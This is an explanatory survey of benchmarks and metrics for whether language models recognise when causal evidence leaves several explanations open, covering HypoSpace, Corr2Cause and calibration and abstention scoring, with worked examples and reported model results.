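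In a second example, the researchers gave models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures showed bias against women. Every model either attributed the raw differences in success rates to gender or suggested Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data reverses within each group. A proper analysis found no statistical evidence of bias in any discipline, and women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive ones. Chance could explain the differences, but none of the models mentioned it. CausalDS's identifiability labels would not catch this mistake, because identifiability assumes unlimited data, which rules out chance as an explanation.

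## Tests that ask for every explanation that fits

An agent that correctly abstains on the irrigation question has recognised that the evidence leaves the effect open, but it may still be unable to list the explanations that fit. Some benchmarks test this ability by asking for the full list, or for a verdict that depends on every explanation on it. The researchers have to know the full list in advance, so they mostly use small artificial problems in which a computer can check every possibility.

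### Counting the graphs that fit

Take three variables, A, B and C, and suppose that disturbing A changes both B and C. There are 25 possible causal graphs without loops on three named variables, and five of them predict this result:

1. A → B and A → C, with no arrow between B and C
2. A → B, A → C and B → C
3. A → B, A → C and C → B
4. A → B → C, with no direct arrow from A to C
5. A → C → B, with no direct arrow from A to B

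Suppose that disturbing B changes C but not A. Only graphs 2 and 4 predict this, and they differ only in whether A also acts on C directly. Both predict that disturbing C changes nothing else, so that experiment can't distinguish them.

The three experiments establish that A affects C, but not whether it does so only through B or also directly. Repeating them wouldn't help, and no other variable is left to disturb. An experimenter could decide between the two graphs by disturbing A while holding B fixed, since C would then change only if A acts on it directly.

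### How HypoSpace scores a list

HypoSpace, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, includes problems of this kind, with more variables. The model receives several observations, each showing which variables change when another is disturbed, and proposes causal graphs that would produce those changes.

In the second set of problems, the model gets a top view of a grid with blocks on some squares and must work out how high each stack might be. If stacks can be up to three blocks high, three occupied squares allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements. In the third set, which concerns inheritance, each parent either has a trait or lacks it, and the model proposes logical formulas, such as "mother AND NOT father", that match the observed offspring.

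For every problem, a program lists the whole admissible set and checks the model's proposals against the observations, so no person or language model has to grade them. The model makes its proposals one at a time and can see its earlier ones. If it makes N proposals and M explanations are admissible, its scores are:

- *Validity* = (proposals that fit the observations) / N
- *Uniqueness* = (proposals that repeat no earlier one) / N
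- *Recovery* = (proposals that fit and repeat no earlier one) / M

N usually equals M, so a perfect run gives each explanation exactly once. Suppose a model makes five proposals for the first experiment above: three different graphs that fit, a repeat of one of them, and a graph that doesn't fit. Its validity is 4/5, its uniqueness is 4/5 because the wrong graph isn't a repeat, and its recovery is 3/5.

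### Complete lists, until the lists get long

Chen and colleagues tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. They also tested the three strongest on a larger causal problem with 160 admissible graphs.

| Model | Validity, six variables | Uniqueness, six variables | Recovery, six variables | Recovery, 160 graphs | Recovery, hardest formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
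| GPT-5 | 100% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 72.4% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2% | 81.2% | 79.5% | not tested | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.3% | 90.0% | 51.1% | not tested | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 22.9% | 6.7% | not tested | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.4% | 38.0% | 2.3% | not tested | 11.0% |

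With six variables, the best three models found nearly every graph that fit the observations. GPT-4o found very few because it kept repeating the same ones, though most of its graphs fit. Llama also found very few, because about nine in ten of its graphs didn't fit.

When 160 graphs fitted the evidence, the best three models still proposed only graphs that fitted, and they missed some only because they repeated others. About 46 of GPT-5's 160 attempts were graphs it had already given. A test that scored only single answers would have given all three models full marks.

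Chen and colleagues call this *mode collapse*, meaning that a model keeps returning to the same few answers, but the scores at this size are weak evidence of it. A program that picked from the 160 graphs uniformly at random, ignoring its earlier picks, would recover about 63% of them on average. GPT-5 and Gemini did a little better than that and Grok 4 a little worse. The three models should have done much better, because they had access to their earlier proposals, but a model that was equally likely to propose any graph and failed to avoid repeats in a long list would score about the same. The results for blocks are similar, with the three models recovering between 64.8% and 79.2% of the 125 admissible arrangements.

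A short program can list every explanation that fits, so an agent able to write code might find the causal problems easy. The scores measure how well a model does when it has to keep track of the explanations without running code.

### A preference for short explanations

The formulas were harder. Even GPT-5 recovered less than half of the admissible set at the hardest level, and about a third of its proposals didn't fit the observations. All seven models were strongly biased toward short formulas. GPT-5 recovered 68% of those with up to three logical operators, but no model recovered any with four or five.

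The scoring makes this failure look worse than it is. HypoSpace treats "x AND y" and "y AND x" as one formula, but counts "NOT (x OR y)" and "(NOT x) AND (NOT y)" as two, although they give the same result for every pair of parents. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, which allow only 16 different rules, and a single observation reduces these to eight. One problem with a single observation had 40 admissible formulas, so many of them must be different ways of writing the same rule. A model that omits a long formula may have missed only a rewording of a rule it had already given.

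The causal problems are better evidence, because graphs with different arrows represent different causal explanations. With six variables, Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of the graphs with up to three arrows and 36% of those with more, while DeepSeek-R1 recovered 96% and 66%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 recovered at least 98% of both kinds. Some models are therefore much more likely to miss complicated causal explanations than simple ones, even when asked for all of them, but the strongest models were not on problems of this size.

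A model that prefers simple rules may still be able to use complicated ones. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 saw labelled strings of binary digits. One possible rule copied the first digit, and the other took the majority of three other digits. When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4 used the simple one, and when they fitted only the majority rule, it used that. Choosing the simple rule is sensible when a model has to make one prediction, but it is a mistake to treat that rule as the only one that fits.

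Chen and colleagues found an example of this fault in the models' written reasoning. They gave three models the problem with 40 admissible formulas and asked them to explain each formula they considered. GPT-4o claimed to have covered all the possibilities after finding nine. Grok 4 found 22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, and both indicated that their lists were sufficient. The researchers used only one problem and inferred why each model stopped by searching its reasoning for keywords. Still, GPT-4o was overconfident in claiming that its list was complete.

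### More randomness, more attempts, more structure

If a model favours some explanations over others, making its choice of words more random might help. Chen and colleagues varied the *temperature*, the setting that controls this randomness, for three models on the hardest formulas. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery rose from 46.0% to 50.3%, while Claude Opus 4's fell from 23.0% to 17.1% and then rose to 24.9%. GPT-4o did best at the middle setting. These differences are small compared with the variation between problems.

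Tripling the number of attempts didn't reliably help either. Recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini. The limit on repeated sampling derived earlier would explain slow gains but not losses. Extra attempts can't remove an explanation that a run has already found, so Gemini's fall must reflect differences between the runs.

The researchers also tried *complexity-stratified decoding*, which prompts the model for formulas with no operators, then one, then two, and so on. Judging from the published percentages, the test set had 49 short formulas and 29 long ones. No model found any of the long formulas under ordinary prompting. With the new method, Grok 4 found five, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Llama found one each. But this left fewer attempts for short formulas. The overall share of formulas recovered rose for four models, including Claude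 (from 17.9% to 25.6%), and fell for the other three, including DeepSeek-R1 (from 25.6% to 6.4%).

Even these mixed results depended on information from the answer key. Chen and colleagues divided the attempts according to how many admissible formulas existed at each level of complexity, which nobody would know outside a benchmark.

### Six yeast genes

One problem used published data on six yeast genes. Biologists had removed each gene on its own and seven pairs of genes together, and recorded how well the yeast grew. Chen and colleagues reduced each result to alive or dead and listed the logical hypotheses that fitted the results. For one pair, the yeast died only when both genes were missing, and that result ruled out more hypotheses than any other double removal.

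On the yeast problem, GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every hypothesis that fit the data, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 85.7% of them, and the other three models proposed none that fit. Every score is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that about seven hypotheses were admissible. The scores don't support the claim in Chen and colleagues' introduction that over 100 hypotheses remained consistent with the data and that models' performance collapsed as it had on the artificial problems. The case shows that real experiments can leave several hypotheses open, but it is too small to show how models perform when many hypotheses fit.

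### Whether a model would volunteer the alternatives

HypoSpace prompts the model to propose alternatives, but a parent who asks why children are aggressive does not. A model could therefore recover every graph in the benchmark and still tell the parent that the games are to blame. Conversely, a model that repeats itself after a hundred graphs might easily name three explanations for a playground survey.

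The closest newer evidence comes from *Many Solutions, One Answer*, in which Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open-weight models logic puzzles with two to six solutions. They asked for only one solution and told the models that any was acceptable. In repeated samples, every model favoured one solution far more than if it had chosen evenly among them. When the researchers added clues that only a neglected solution satisfied, the models usually found it. On symbolic puzzles with six solutions, three of the models gave the least frequent solution in only 4% to 10% of replies, but found it at least 95% of the time with clues. The models could still find solutions they rarely gave, though the clues also made the puzzles easier.

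Different models also tended to favour the same solution. Any two of the six models shared a favourite on 63% to 91% of the symbolic puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of them had chosen at random. If this carries over to causal questions, agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems.

A model's most common answer was often the first solution that an orderly search would reach, starting with the item that had the fewest options left. Asking for a random choice hardly changed how evenly the models spread their answers over the solutions. Shuffling the labels and the order of the facts raised the measure of evenness by 28 to 43 percentage points on the symbolic puzzles, but didn't help when the task was to find a meeting time. Hou and Tang did not test causal questions, where background knowledge might matter more than the order of the facts.

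Real causal questions also come without a fixed list of candidates. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers described odd behaviour in language models and asked frontier models to guess the cause without giving them a list. For every combination of model and behaviour, the first three guesses included the cause that earlier investigators had reported in at least 60% of samples. This measures whether a model thinks of one particular cause, not whether it finds all the causes that fit.

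A list of causes can still mislead. *Position* (2026), a paper about inferring mechanisms in science, uses *narrative collapse* to mean turning several compatible mechanisms into one output that appears more settled than the evidence warrants. It acknowledges that many systems list several factors when prompted, but counts a ranked list as a possible case of collapse. For example, the list "games, temperament and bullying" might mean that all three contribute or that any one of them could account for the data.

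OpenHypBench, introduced in *Searching for What Matters* (2026), tests agents on the first kind of list. Each simulated dataset contains many causes that operate together, such as a discount that raises sales and a marketing effect limited to one group of customers. An agent that misses one of these causes gives an incomplete account, whereas an agent that misses a graph in HypoSpace overlooks a rival to its own account. The best agent found 51% of the 351 planted causes, and 47% of its proposals held up when the evaluator intervened on the simulated system. In many failures, the agent found the right variable but misdescribed how or when it mattered.

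### Claims that must hold in every graph

A test can also cover every explanation that fits without requiring a list. Each problem in Corr2Cause, the benchmark mentioned earlier, gives the correlations between variables, states which variables become independent when others are held fixed, and makes a causal claim. The correct answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every causal graph that fits this information.

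Suppose that A, B and C are all correlated, but A and C become independent once B is fixed. The data fit two chains, A → B → C and C → B → A, and a fork, A ← B → C. In Corr2Cause, the correct answer is "no" both for "A directly causes B", which holds in only one of the three, and for "B is a common effect of A and C", which holds in none. The test therefore penalises a model for endorsing a claim the data leave open, but doesn't show whether the model can distinguish such a claim from one the data rule out.

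GPT-4 did poorly on the original test, with an F1 score of 29.1 against 20.4 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true claims the model found. Judging from its published scores, GPT-4 accepted roughly a third of the claims it should have rejected.

Reasoning models did much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025, *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*) told models to follow the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for finding which causal graphs fit the evidence. It first finds which variables are directly linked, then identifies common effects, then works out which other arrows must follow. With all the instructions in one prompt, o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6. With a separate prompt for each of the three stages and a fourth for judging the claim, they scored 83.8 and 79.8.

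The algorithm summarises the admissible set in a single drawing, known as a CPDAG. As *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains, the drawing has an arrow where an edge points the same way in every graph and a plain line where its direction varies. The two chains and the fork become A — B — C. A CPDAG can represent a large set without listing its members, so a model that writes one can't list the same graph twice.

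In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) had models write out the drawing in a fixed format and then check the claim against it. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's average score over three runs from 77.5 to 86.5. In an audit of the full test, the model's drawing matched the correct one exactly in 75.9% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini improved less, from 85.4 to 88.6.

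In one run without the drawing, Qwen was mainly too cautious, wrongly endorsing only 27 of 982 claims but rejecting 61 of the 180 it should have accepted. Writing the analysis as prose before answering raised wrong endorsements to 71, whereas writing the drawing lowered them to 20 and reduced wrong rejections to 28. In small trials with seven or eight variables, the one-step method found only 9% to 18% of the true claims. The drawing helped there too, raising the score from 28.4 to 91.9 on one set of seven-variable graphs and from 9.3 to 60.0 on the eight-variable set.

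A test with no true claims would miss this kind of error. Roy and Parbhoo's extension of Corr2Cause has 18,000 questions on graphs of 7 to 24 variables, but the correct answer to every question is "no". The same is true of CausalT5K's intervention rung.

The good results on Corr2Cause also depend on detailed instructions. When Sun and colleagues replaced the description of the PC algorithm with a brief request for a causal analysis, Qwen's score fell from 86.4 to 36.2, even though it still had to write down a graph before answering.

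## Measuring whether confidence tracks identifiability

Corr2Cause grades a model's verdict and HypoSpace grades its list, but neither measures how sure the model is. Suppose a chatbot reads the playground survey, blames the games and adds that it is 95% sure. That figure could describe any of three things:

- *Correctness*: how likely the answer is to be right.
- *Answerability*: how likely it is that the evidence settles the question.
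- *Spread*: how the model divides its belief between games, temperament and bullying.

A careful reader might give the games story a probability of only 50% and still be 99% sure that the survey can't show whether it is right. In *SILICA*, Xu and Guan (2026) treat confidence as a model's chance of being correct, and identifiability as a property of the evidence, the question and the hypotheses under consideration. They argue that when the evidence fits several hypotheses that give different answers, a guess is the wrong reply even if the model reports low confidence in it.

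Most research on calibration compares confidence with correctness, even when it studies insufficient evidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) requires a model's confidence before answering to match how often it would answer correctly from the evidence it has. When new evidence changes that success rate, the confidence should change by the same amount. In one case, a two-day-old boy had a swollen abdomen. Given his history and an X-ray, Qwen3.5-9B correctly diagnosed Hirschsprung disease in four attempts out of ten, but put the probability that it had enough information at 99%. With a biopsy added, it was right every time.

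This approach reveals the model's overconfidence, but it counts evidence as sufficient whenever the model tends to be right. If a model guessed Hirschsprung disease every time and was usually right, the evidence available before the biopsy would be counted as sufficient.

### Brier score, calibration error and AUROC

For each case i, let cᵢ be the stated probability that a claim is true, and let oᵢ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. The claim is that the answer is right when measuring correctness, and that the question is identifiable when measuring answerability.

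The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence cᵢ and the outcome oᵢ (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)². Lower is better. If the true probability of a correct answer is p, stating c gives an expected score of (c − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest at c = p, so a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins of similar confidence. In each bin, one takes the gap between the average confidence and the actual frequency, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

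ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |frequency in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gave a higher number to a randomly chosen identifiable question than to a randomly chosen non-identifiable one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Decisions to answer or abstain need two further rates. The missed abstention rate is the share of non-identifiable questions that the model answers, and the false abstention rate is the share of identifiable questions that it declines. (The CausalDS percentages given earlier use a different denominator.)

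### Two models and a hundred questions

A test might have 60 identifiable and 40 non-identifiable questions. It could give one point for each correct answer to an identifiable question and one for each abstention on a non-identifiable question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to identifiable questions | 57 | 34 |
| Wrong answers to identifiable questions | 3 | 2 |
| False abstentions | 0 | 24 |
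| Correct abstentions | 0 | 36 |
| Missed abstentions | 40 | 4 |
| Score out of 100 | 57 | 70 |

B does better, but 24 of its 60 abstentions (40%) are false. Someone who brings B the results of a sound experiment has a 40% chance of being told that the evidence can't settle the question. A answers in every case, including the 40 where the evidence doesn't support an answer.

Suppose A also claims 95% confidence in each answer. It answers 57 of the 60 identifiable questions correctly, or 95%, so it would appear perfectly calibrated on a test with only identifiable questions.

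If A says there is a 95% chance that each question is answerable, its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625. A forecaster who hadn't read the questions but knew that 60% were answerable could say 60% every time and get a better (lower) score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

B could do better than both by assigning a 90% probability of identifiability to the questions it answers and 40% to those it declines. These figures would be accurate because 36 of the 40 questions it answers are identifiable, as are 24 of the 60 it declines.

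| Stated probability that the question is answerable | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 95% | 0.3625 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Constant forecast: always 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: 90% when answering, 40% when abstaining | 0.18 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Perfect knowledge: 100% or 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The constant forecast has no calibration error, even though it gives every question the same confidence. A low ECE therefore means little without a measure of ranking.

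### What a wrong decision costs

The scores of 57 and 70 treat every mistake as equally bad. Let a missed abstention cost M and a false one F, and let r be the probability that the question is identifiable. If we ignore wrong answers to identifiable questions for a moment, answering costs (1 − r)M on average and abstaining costs rF. It is then better to answer when

r > M / (M + F).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and B is right to abstain on questions it rates at 40%. If a false abstention is twice as harmful, perhaps because a patient goes untreated, the threshold drops to a third, and B should answer those questions.

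To account for wrong answers to identifiable questions, let a be the chance of answering such a question correctly and W the penalty for answering it wrong. Answering is better than abstaining when (1 − r)M + r(1 − a)W < rF. In the example, if W equals M, the total penalty is 43M for A and 6M + 24F for B. A is the better choice when the penalty for a false abstention is more than about 1.5 times the penalty for a missed one.

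A model can apply such a rule only if it knows how errors are penalized. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence and the matching penalty for errors in the instructions. Models seem to act on their confidence to some extent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 study of abstention on short factual questions, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model abstained, even after controlling for a separate, calibrated confidence measure. However, the study measured confidence that an answer was correct, not confidence that the evidence was enough to identify a single explanation.

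A model can be highly confident in the right answer and still give it too early or too late. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models medical case reports one observation at a time and labelling the point at which only one of ten diagnoses still fitted. Answering before that point counts as a missed abstention, and waiting after it as a false abstention. Qwen3-8B answered early in 99.1% of cases. Larger and newer models answered early less often, but many kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient. At the labelled point, the models that had not yet answered gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86.

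### Odds that should not move

Spread is harder to check because nobody knows the right probabilities for games, temperament and bullying. But Bayes' rule says how they should change:

P(games | survey) / P(temperament | survey) = [P(survey | games) / P(survey | temperament)] × P(games) / P(temperament).

The stories predict the survey equally well, so the fraction in square brackets is 1 and the survey should leave the odds unchanged.

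This allows a test that doesn't require knowing which story is true. An evaluator describes the three stories to a model and asks for their probabilities, then does the same in a fresh conversation that includes the survey. If the model goes from 50%, 25% and 25% to 80%, 10% and 10%, the odds it gives games over temperament have risen from 2 to 8. Nothing in the survey justifies this fourfold increase. The logarithm of the ratio between the new and old odds, here ln 4 ≈ 1.39, is a convenient measure of the drift, and a model passes if it is zero.

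The comparison has to use odds because the probabilities of two explanations can legitimately change when evidence rules out a third. Suppose records show that the games came before the aggression, and the games and bullying explanations predict this timing equally well. If the records rule out temperament, the probability of the games explanation rises from 50% to 67% and that of bullying from 25% to 33%, but the odds between them remain 2 to 1.

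A model can also err by lowering its confidence too far. If it changed its probabilities to one third for each story after reading the survey, it would be abandoning its earlier judgment because of uninformative evidence. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), people made the same mistake. Narrative clues that carried no information often led participants to reset their belief to exactly 50%, undoing what they had learned from earlier, useful clues. Resets became rare when participants read a message plainly stating that there was no new information.

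A model can pass the test and still be poorly calibrated. A model that was 95% sure of the games story both before and after the survey would pass, whether or not it had grounds for that belief. *Entropy*, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out the probabilities are. With three stories, it is at most 1.10, when all are equally likely. It is 1.04 for the 50–25–25 split and 0.23 if one story has 95% and the other two share the rest equally. Entropy alone can't determine which of these distributions the background knowledge warrants.

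### When equivalent graphs do not predict equally well

The test assumes that each story comes with its numbers fixed. If a story leaves some numbers open, what matters is how well it predicts the data on average, over all the values considered plausible beforehand:

P(data | G) = ∫ P(data | θ, G) p(θ | G) dθ,

where G is the graph, θ its unknown parameters and p(θ | G) the prior on them. Two observationally equivalent graphs can fit the data equally well at their best and still differ on this average.

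Take another school, where 50 of 100 children play violent games but only 20 are aggressive. For the games story, treat every value of P(X=1), P(Y=1 | X=1) and P(Y=1 | X=0) as equally likely, and do the same for the temperament story with X and Y swapped. The integrals then give

P(data | games) / P(data | temperament) = (21 × 81) / (51 × 51) ≈ 0.65.

A perfect reasoner with these priors would shift the odds towards temperament by a factor of about 1.5. A larger sample with the same proportions would leave the factor at about 1.56, so the shift comes from the priors rather than growing support in the data. In the original survey, half the children play and half are aggressive, so the factor is exactly 1.

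A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the numbers in each story or by choosing priors that treat equivalent graphs alike. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) takes the second approach, using unequal priors on two parameters so that two equivalent directions each have a probability of one half.

Data can justify favoring one direction of an arrow even when they don't identify the whole graph. The data in the earlier example fit A → B → C, C → B → A and A ← B → C. Someone who began with equal belief in all 25 graphs on three variables should now assign each of these a probability of one-third. B → C appears in two of them and C → B in one, so the odds of B → C over C → B have risen from even to 2 to 1. This change is legitimate because the data have ruled out other graphs, including the one in which A and C both point to B.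 *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) gives a similar case, where the two arrows of the true chain receive probabilities of one-third and two-thirds.

The size of such a shift depends on how one spreads belief over the graphs. According to *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026), edge probabilities can lean towards the direction found in more of the equivalent graphs, without support from the data. The unchanged-odds test should therefore compare whole explanations.

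### Running the test

The format of the question can affect how much a model's estimates move. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of an everyday hypothesis in separate calls, with and without a sentence that made it more or less likely. In all 15 configurations, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. But when models give a single estimate, their answers tend to cluster at the extremes. An estimate that starts at 100% can't rise, and its odds are infinite. Asking for five weighted estimates made extreme answers less common in every configuration, but usually made the estimates less responsive to the added sentence. Estimates made with and without the added evidence should therefore use the same format.

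The model also shouldn't see its earlier answer, because it might pass the unchanged-odds test by staying close to that answer. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B identical patient data with different prior estimates of the patient's risk. Raising the prior estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points.

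A control with useless information helps to separate a response to the survey from a response to any extra text. The results of such controls are mixed:

- Zeng and Zhang found that neutral evidence left risk estimates unchanged and redundant evidence moved them by only 0.74 points on average.
- Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that irrelevant passages usually lowered confidence. On science questions, GPT-4o's average fell from 92.5% to 86.1%.
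- Feng and colleagues added either repeated evidence or irrelevant text to a case. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, though neither contained anything new.

Larger models may do better, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pretrained models updated more coherently. But none of these experiments used rival causal stories that fit the evidence equally well. The playground survey is a harder case than an irrelevant passage because it is on topic and seems to support the games story.

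### How to score a range

Replies that give bounds need to be scored differently. CausalDS gives them no credit, and checking whether the range contains the true effect isn't enough. If the temperament explanation is true, the games have zero effect, and a reply of "between −0.1 and 0.1" contains the true value. But the survey data are consistent with any effect from −0.2 to 0.8, so that range is far narrower than the evidence supports.

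The better standard is the set of values that the evidence allows, which for the survey is the range between the sharp bounds. A reply overclaims if it excludes possible values and is vague if it includes impossible ones. One can add the widths of the wrongly excluded and included ranges, giving more weight to the excluded one. The table multiplies the excluded width by 4.

| Reply | Possible values excluded | Impossible values included | Penalty |
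|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Exactly 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

With equal weights, "exactly 0.6" would tie with "−1 to 1", which is true but uninformative. The weight also determines how cautious a model should be when it can't work out the bounds exactly. At a weight of 4, the model does best to state an upper end that it is 80% sure is at least as high as the true upper bound.

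Answers that depend on an assumption are harder to mark. "Between 0 and 0.8, if the games never make a child calmer" is a correct conditional answer, so a marker should compare it with the bounds under that assumption. Someone must then judge whether the assumption is reasonable, because otherwise a model could justify any answer by choosing a suitable assumption. With real data, the marker should also allow for sampling error at the ends of the range.

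For lists of explanations, recovery does a similar job, though only validity penalises wrong entries.

### Twelve models and six published graphs

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study covered here of calibration in causal judgments, and it measures whether confidence tracks correctness. The researchers put about 2.5 million questions to 12 open-weight models. They asked whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair in six published causal graphs on subjects from liver disease to river quality. The models answered yes or no and stated their confidence, under five styles of prompt.

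The models wrongly reported a direct link from A to B for 40.0% of the pairs in which A affects B only through other variables, 36.0% of those in which the arrow runs from B to A, and 28.2% of the other pairs without an arrow from A to B. They stated a confidence of 80% or more in 80.8% of the errors on indirect links, 84.6% of those on reversed links, and 78.4% of those on other pairs, which suggests that they were overconfident about false links generally.

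Kumar and colleagues compared four sources of confidence: the figure the model stated, the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no", the share of prompts that led to the majority answer, and the share of models that gave the majority answer. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, small models | AUROC, large models | Brier, small models | Brier, large models |
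|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated figure | 0.358 | 0.448 | 0.364 | 0.320 |
| Yes/no probabilities | 0.611 | 0.582 | 0.354 | 0.346 |
| Agreement between prompts | 0.661 | 0.772 | 0.176 | 0.127 |
| Agreement between models | 0.692 | 0.704 | 0.149 | 0.139 |

Stated confidence scored below 0.5, so it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Agreement did better on both measures. Part of its advantage in the Brier score may come from better answers, since a majority vote was right more often than a single reply.

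No difference between sources was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the test had almost no chance of finding one. With six graphs, a two-sided Wilcoxon test can't produce a p-value below 2/64, or about 0.031. Four sources make six pairs, and correcting for six comparisons raises that minimum to 0.1875, the lowest value Kumar and colleagues report. Even a source that scored better than another on every graph would have missed the usual cutoff of 0.05. The advantage of agreement is therefore unproven, but this result isn't evidence against it.

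The study measures agreement with published graphs, not identifiability. The models saw names and descriptions but no data, so they had no body of evidence that could determine whether a link exists or leave the question open. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs may also reflect their makers' choices about detail.

Whether one variable "directly" causes another depends on which other variables are in the graph. If a graph runs from exposure to infection to a positive test, exposure causes the test result indirectly. If infection is not in the graph, the same influence is direct. The prompts describe the subject and the two variables but have no place to list the others. Unless the description happens to include that information, a model can't determine whether infection is in the graph, and the question is underdetermined. Some of the 40.0% may therefore be reasonable guesses.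 Confidence of 80% or more would still be too high, but the prompts offered no way to answer that it depends on the other variables.

### Good calibration from guessing

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) illustrates why calibration error is a weak measure on its own. Seven fairly small models classified more than 18,000 sentences based on medical abstracts according to whether each stated a direct cause, a hedged cause, a correlation or no relationship. A random guess would be right about 25% of the time.

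Pythia-1.4B was right 24.8% of the time and had the lowest calibration error, 0.067. Its entropy was 1.34, close to the maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so it spread its probability almost evenly over the four options. Qwen-7B was the most accurate, at 32.8%, but it gave most of its answers a probability above 95%, and its calibration error was 0.49. Pythia resembles the constant 60% forecast in that its confidence is close to its overall accuracy but doesn't help distinguish between cases.

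Dolly-7B is a Pythia model that was further trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy was about the same as Pythia-7B's (24.0% against 25.1%), but its calibration error was higher (0.36 against 0.13). This fits the proposal that post-training can raise a model's confidence without improving its answers. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also count Qwen as instruction-tuned, but they list it as "qwen-7b-base", which suggests it is a base model, so its results add little support.

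These sentences test whether a model can read a causal claim, not whether the evidence behind the claim can identify the cause. "Coffee may reduce the risk of stroke" states a hedged cause whether or not the study behind it could establish one. The models' errors also cannot show which sentences are ambiguous. Depending on the model, 60% to 75% of the questions received consistently wrong answers across paraphrases. The researchers took this as a sign of inherent ambiguity, but a model that favoured one label would produce the same pattern.

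### Base rates, an "unknown" option and model judges

The mix of questions can determine which model scores higher. If 90 of the 100 questions were identifiable and A and B kept the same success rates, A would score 85.5 and B 60. They would tie when about 70% were identifiable. A's claim of 95% on every question would also do almost as well as a constant 90% forecast, with a Brier score of 0.0925 against 0.09. In the largest of Kumar and colleagues' graphs, fewer than 1% of the pairs have an arrow, so a model that always answered "no" would be over 99% accurate.

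Xu and Guan use measures that don't depend on the mix of identifiable and non-identifiable questions. The simplest is the share of identifiable questions a model answers minus the share of non-identifiable ones it answers. Model A answers everything, so it scores 0. Model B answers 60% of identifiable questions and 10% of non-identifiable ones, so it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. These measures are good for comparing models, but a user still needs the real mix to know how often a model will mislead her.

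One benchmark uses invented languages in place of causal cases. Each prompt lists the rules a language might have and gives three clues, which always leave 16 possible languages. In one problem, "helu" means "fox" in all 16, but they split evenly on word order, so a model should answer a question about the word's meaning and abstain on one about word order. Eight model set-ups that had to answer without writing out their reasoning showed almost no ability to tell such questions apart, and their answer rates on the two kinds differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B answered everything, and Qwen2.5-32B abstained on nearly everything.

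Both models had an explicit option to abstain, so offering one isn't enough. Changes to the prompt moved the 32B model's answer rate on answerable questions between 1% and 84.5%, but its answer rate on unanswerable ones moved with it. A researcher who measured only missed abstentions could mistake such a shift for progress. Without the option, a forced "no" can mean either that a claim is false or that the evidence is too weak. But offering the option hints that some questions have no answer, a hint that a parent with a survey wouldn't give. Testing the same cases with and without the option would show how much the hint matters.

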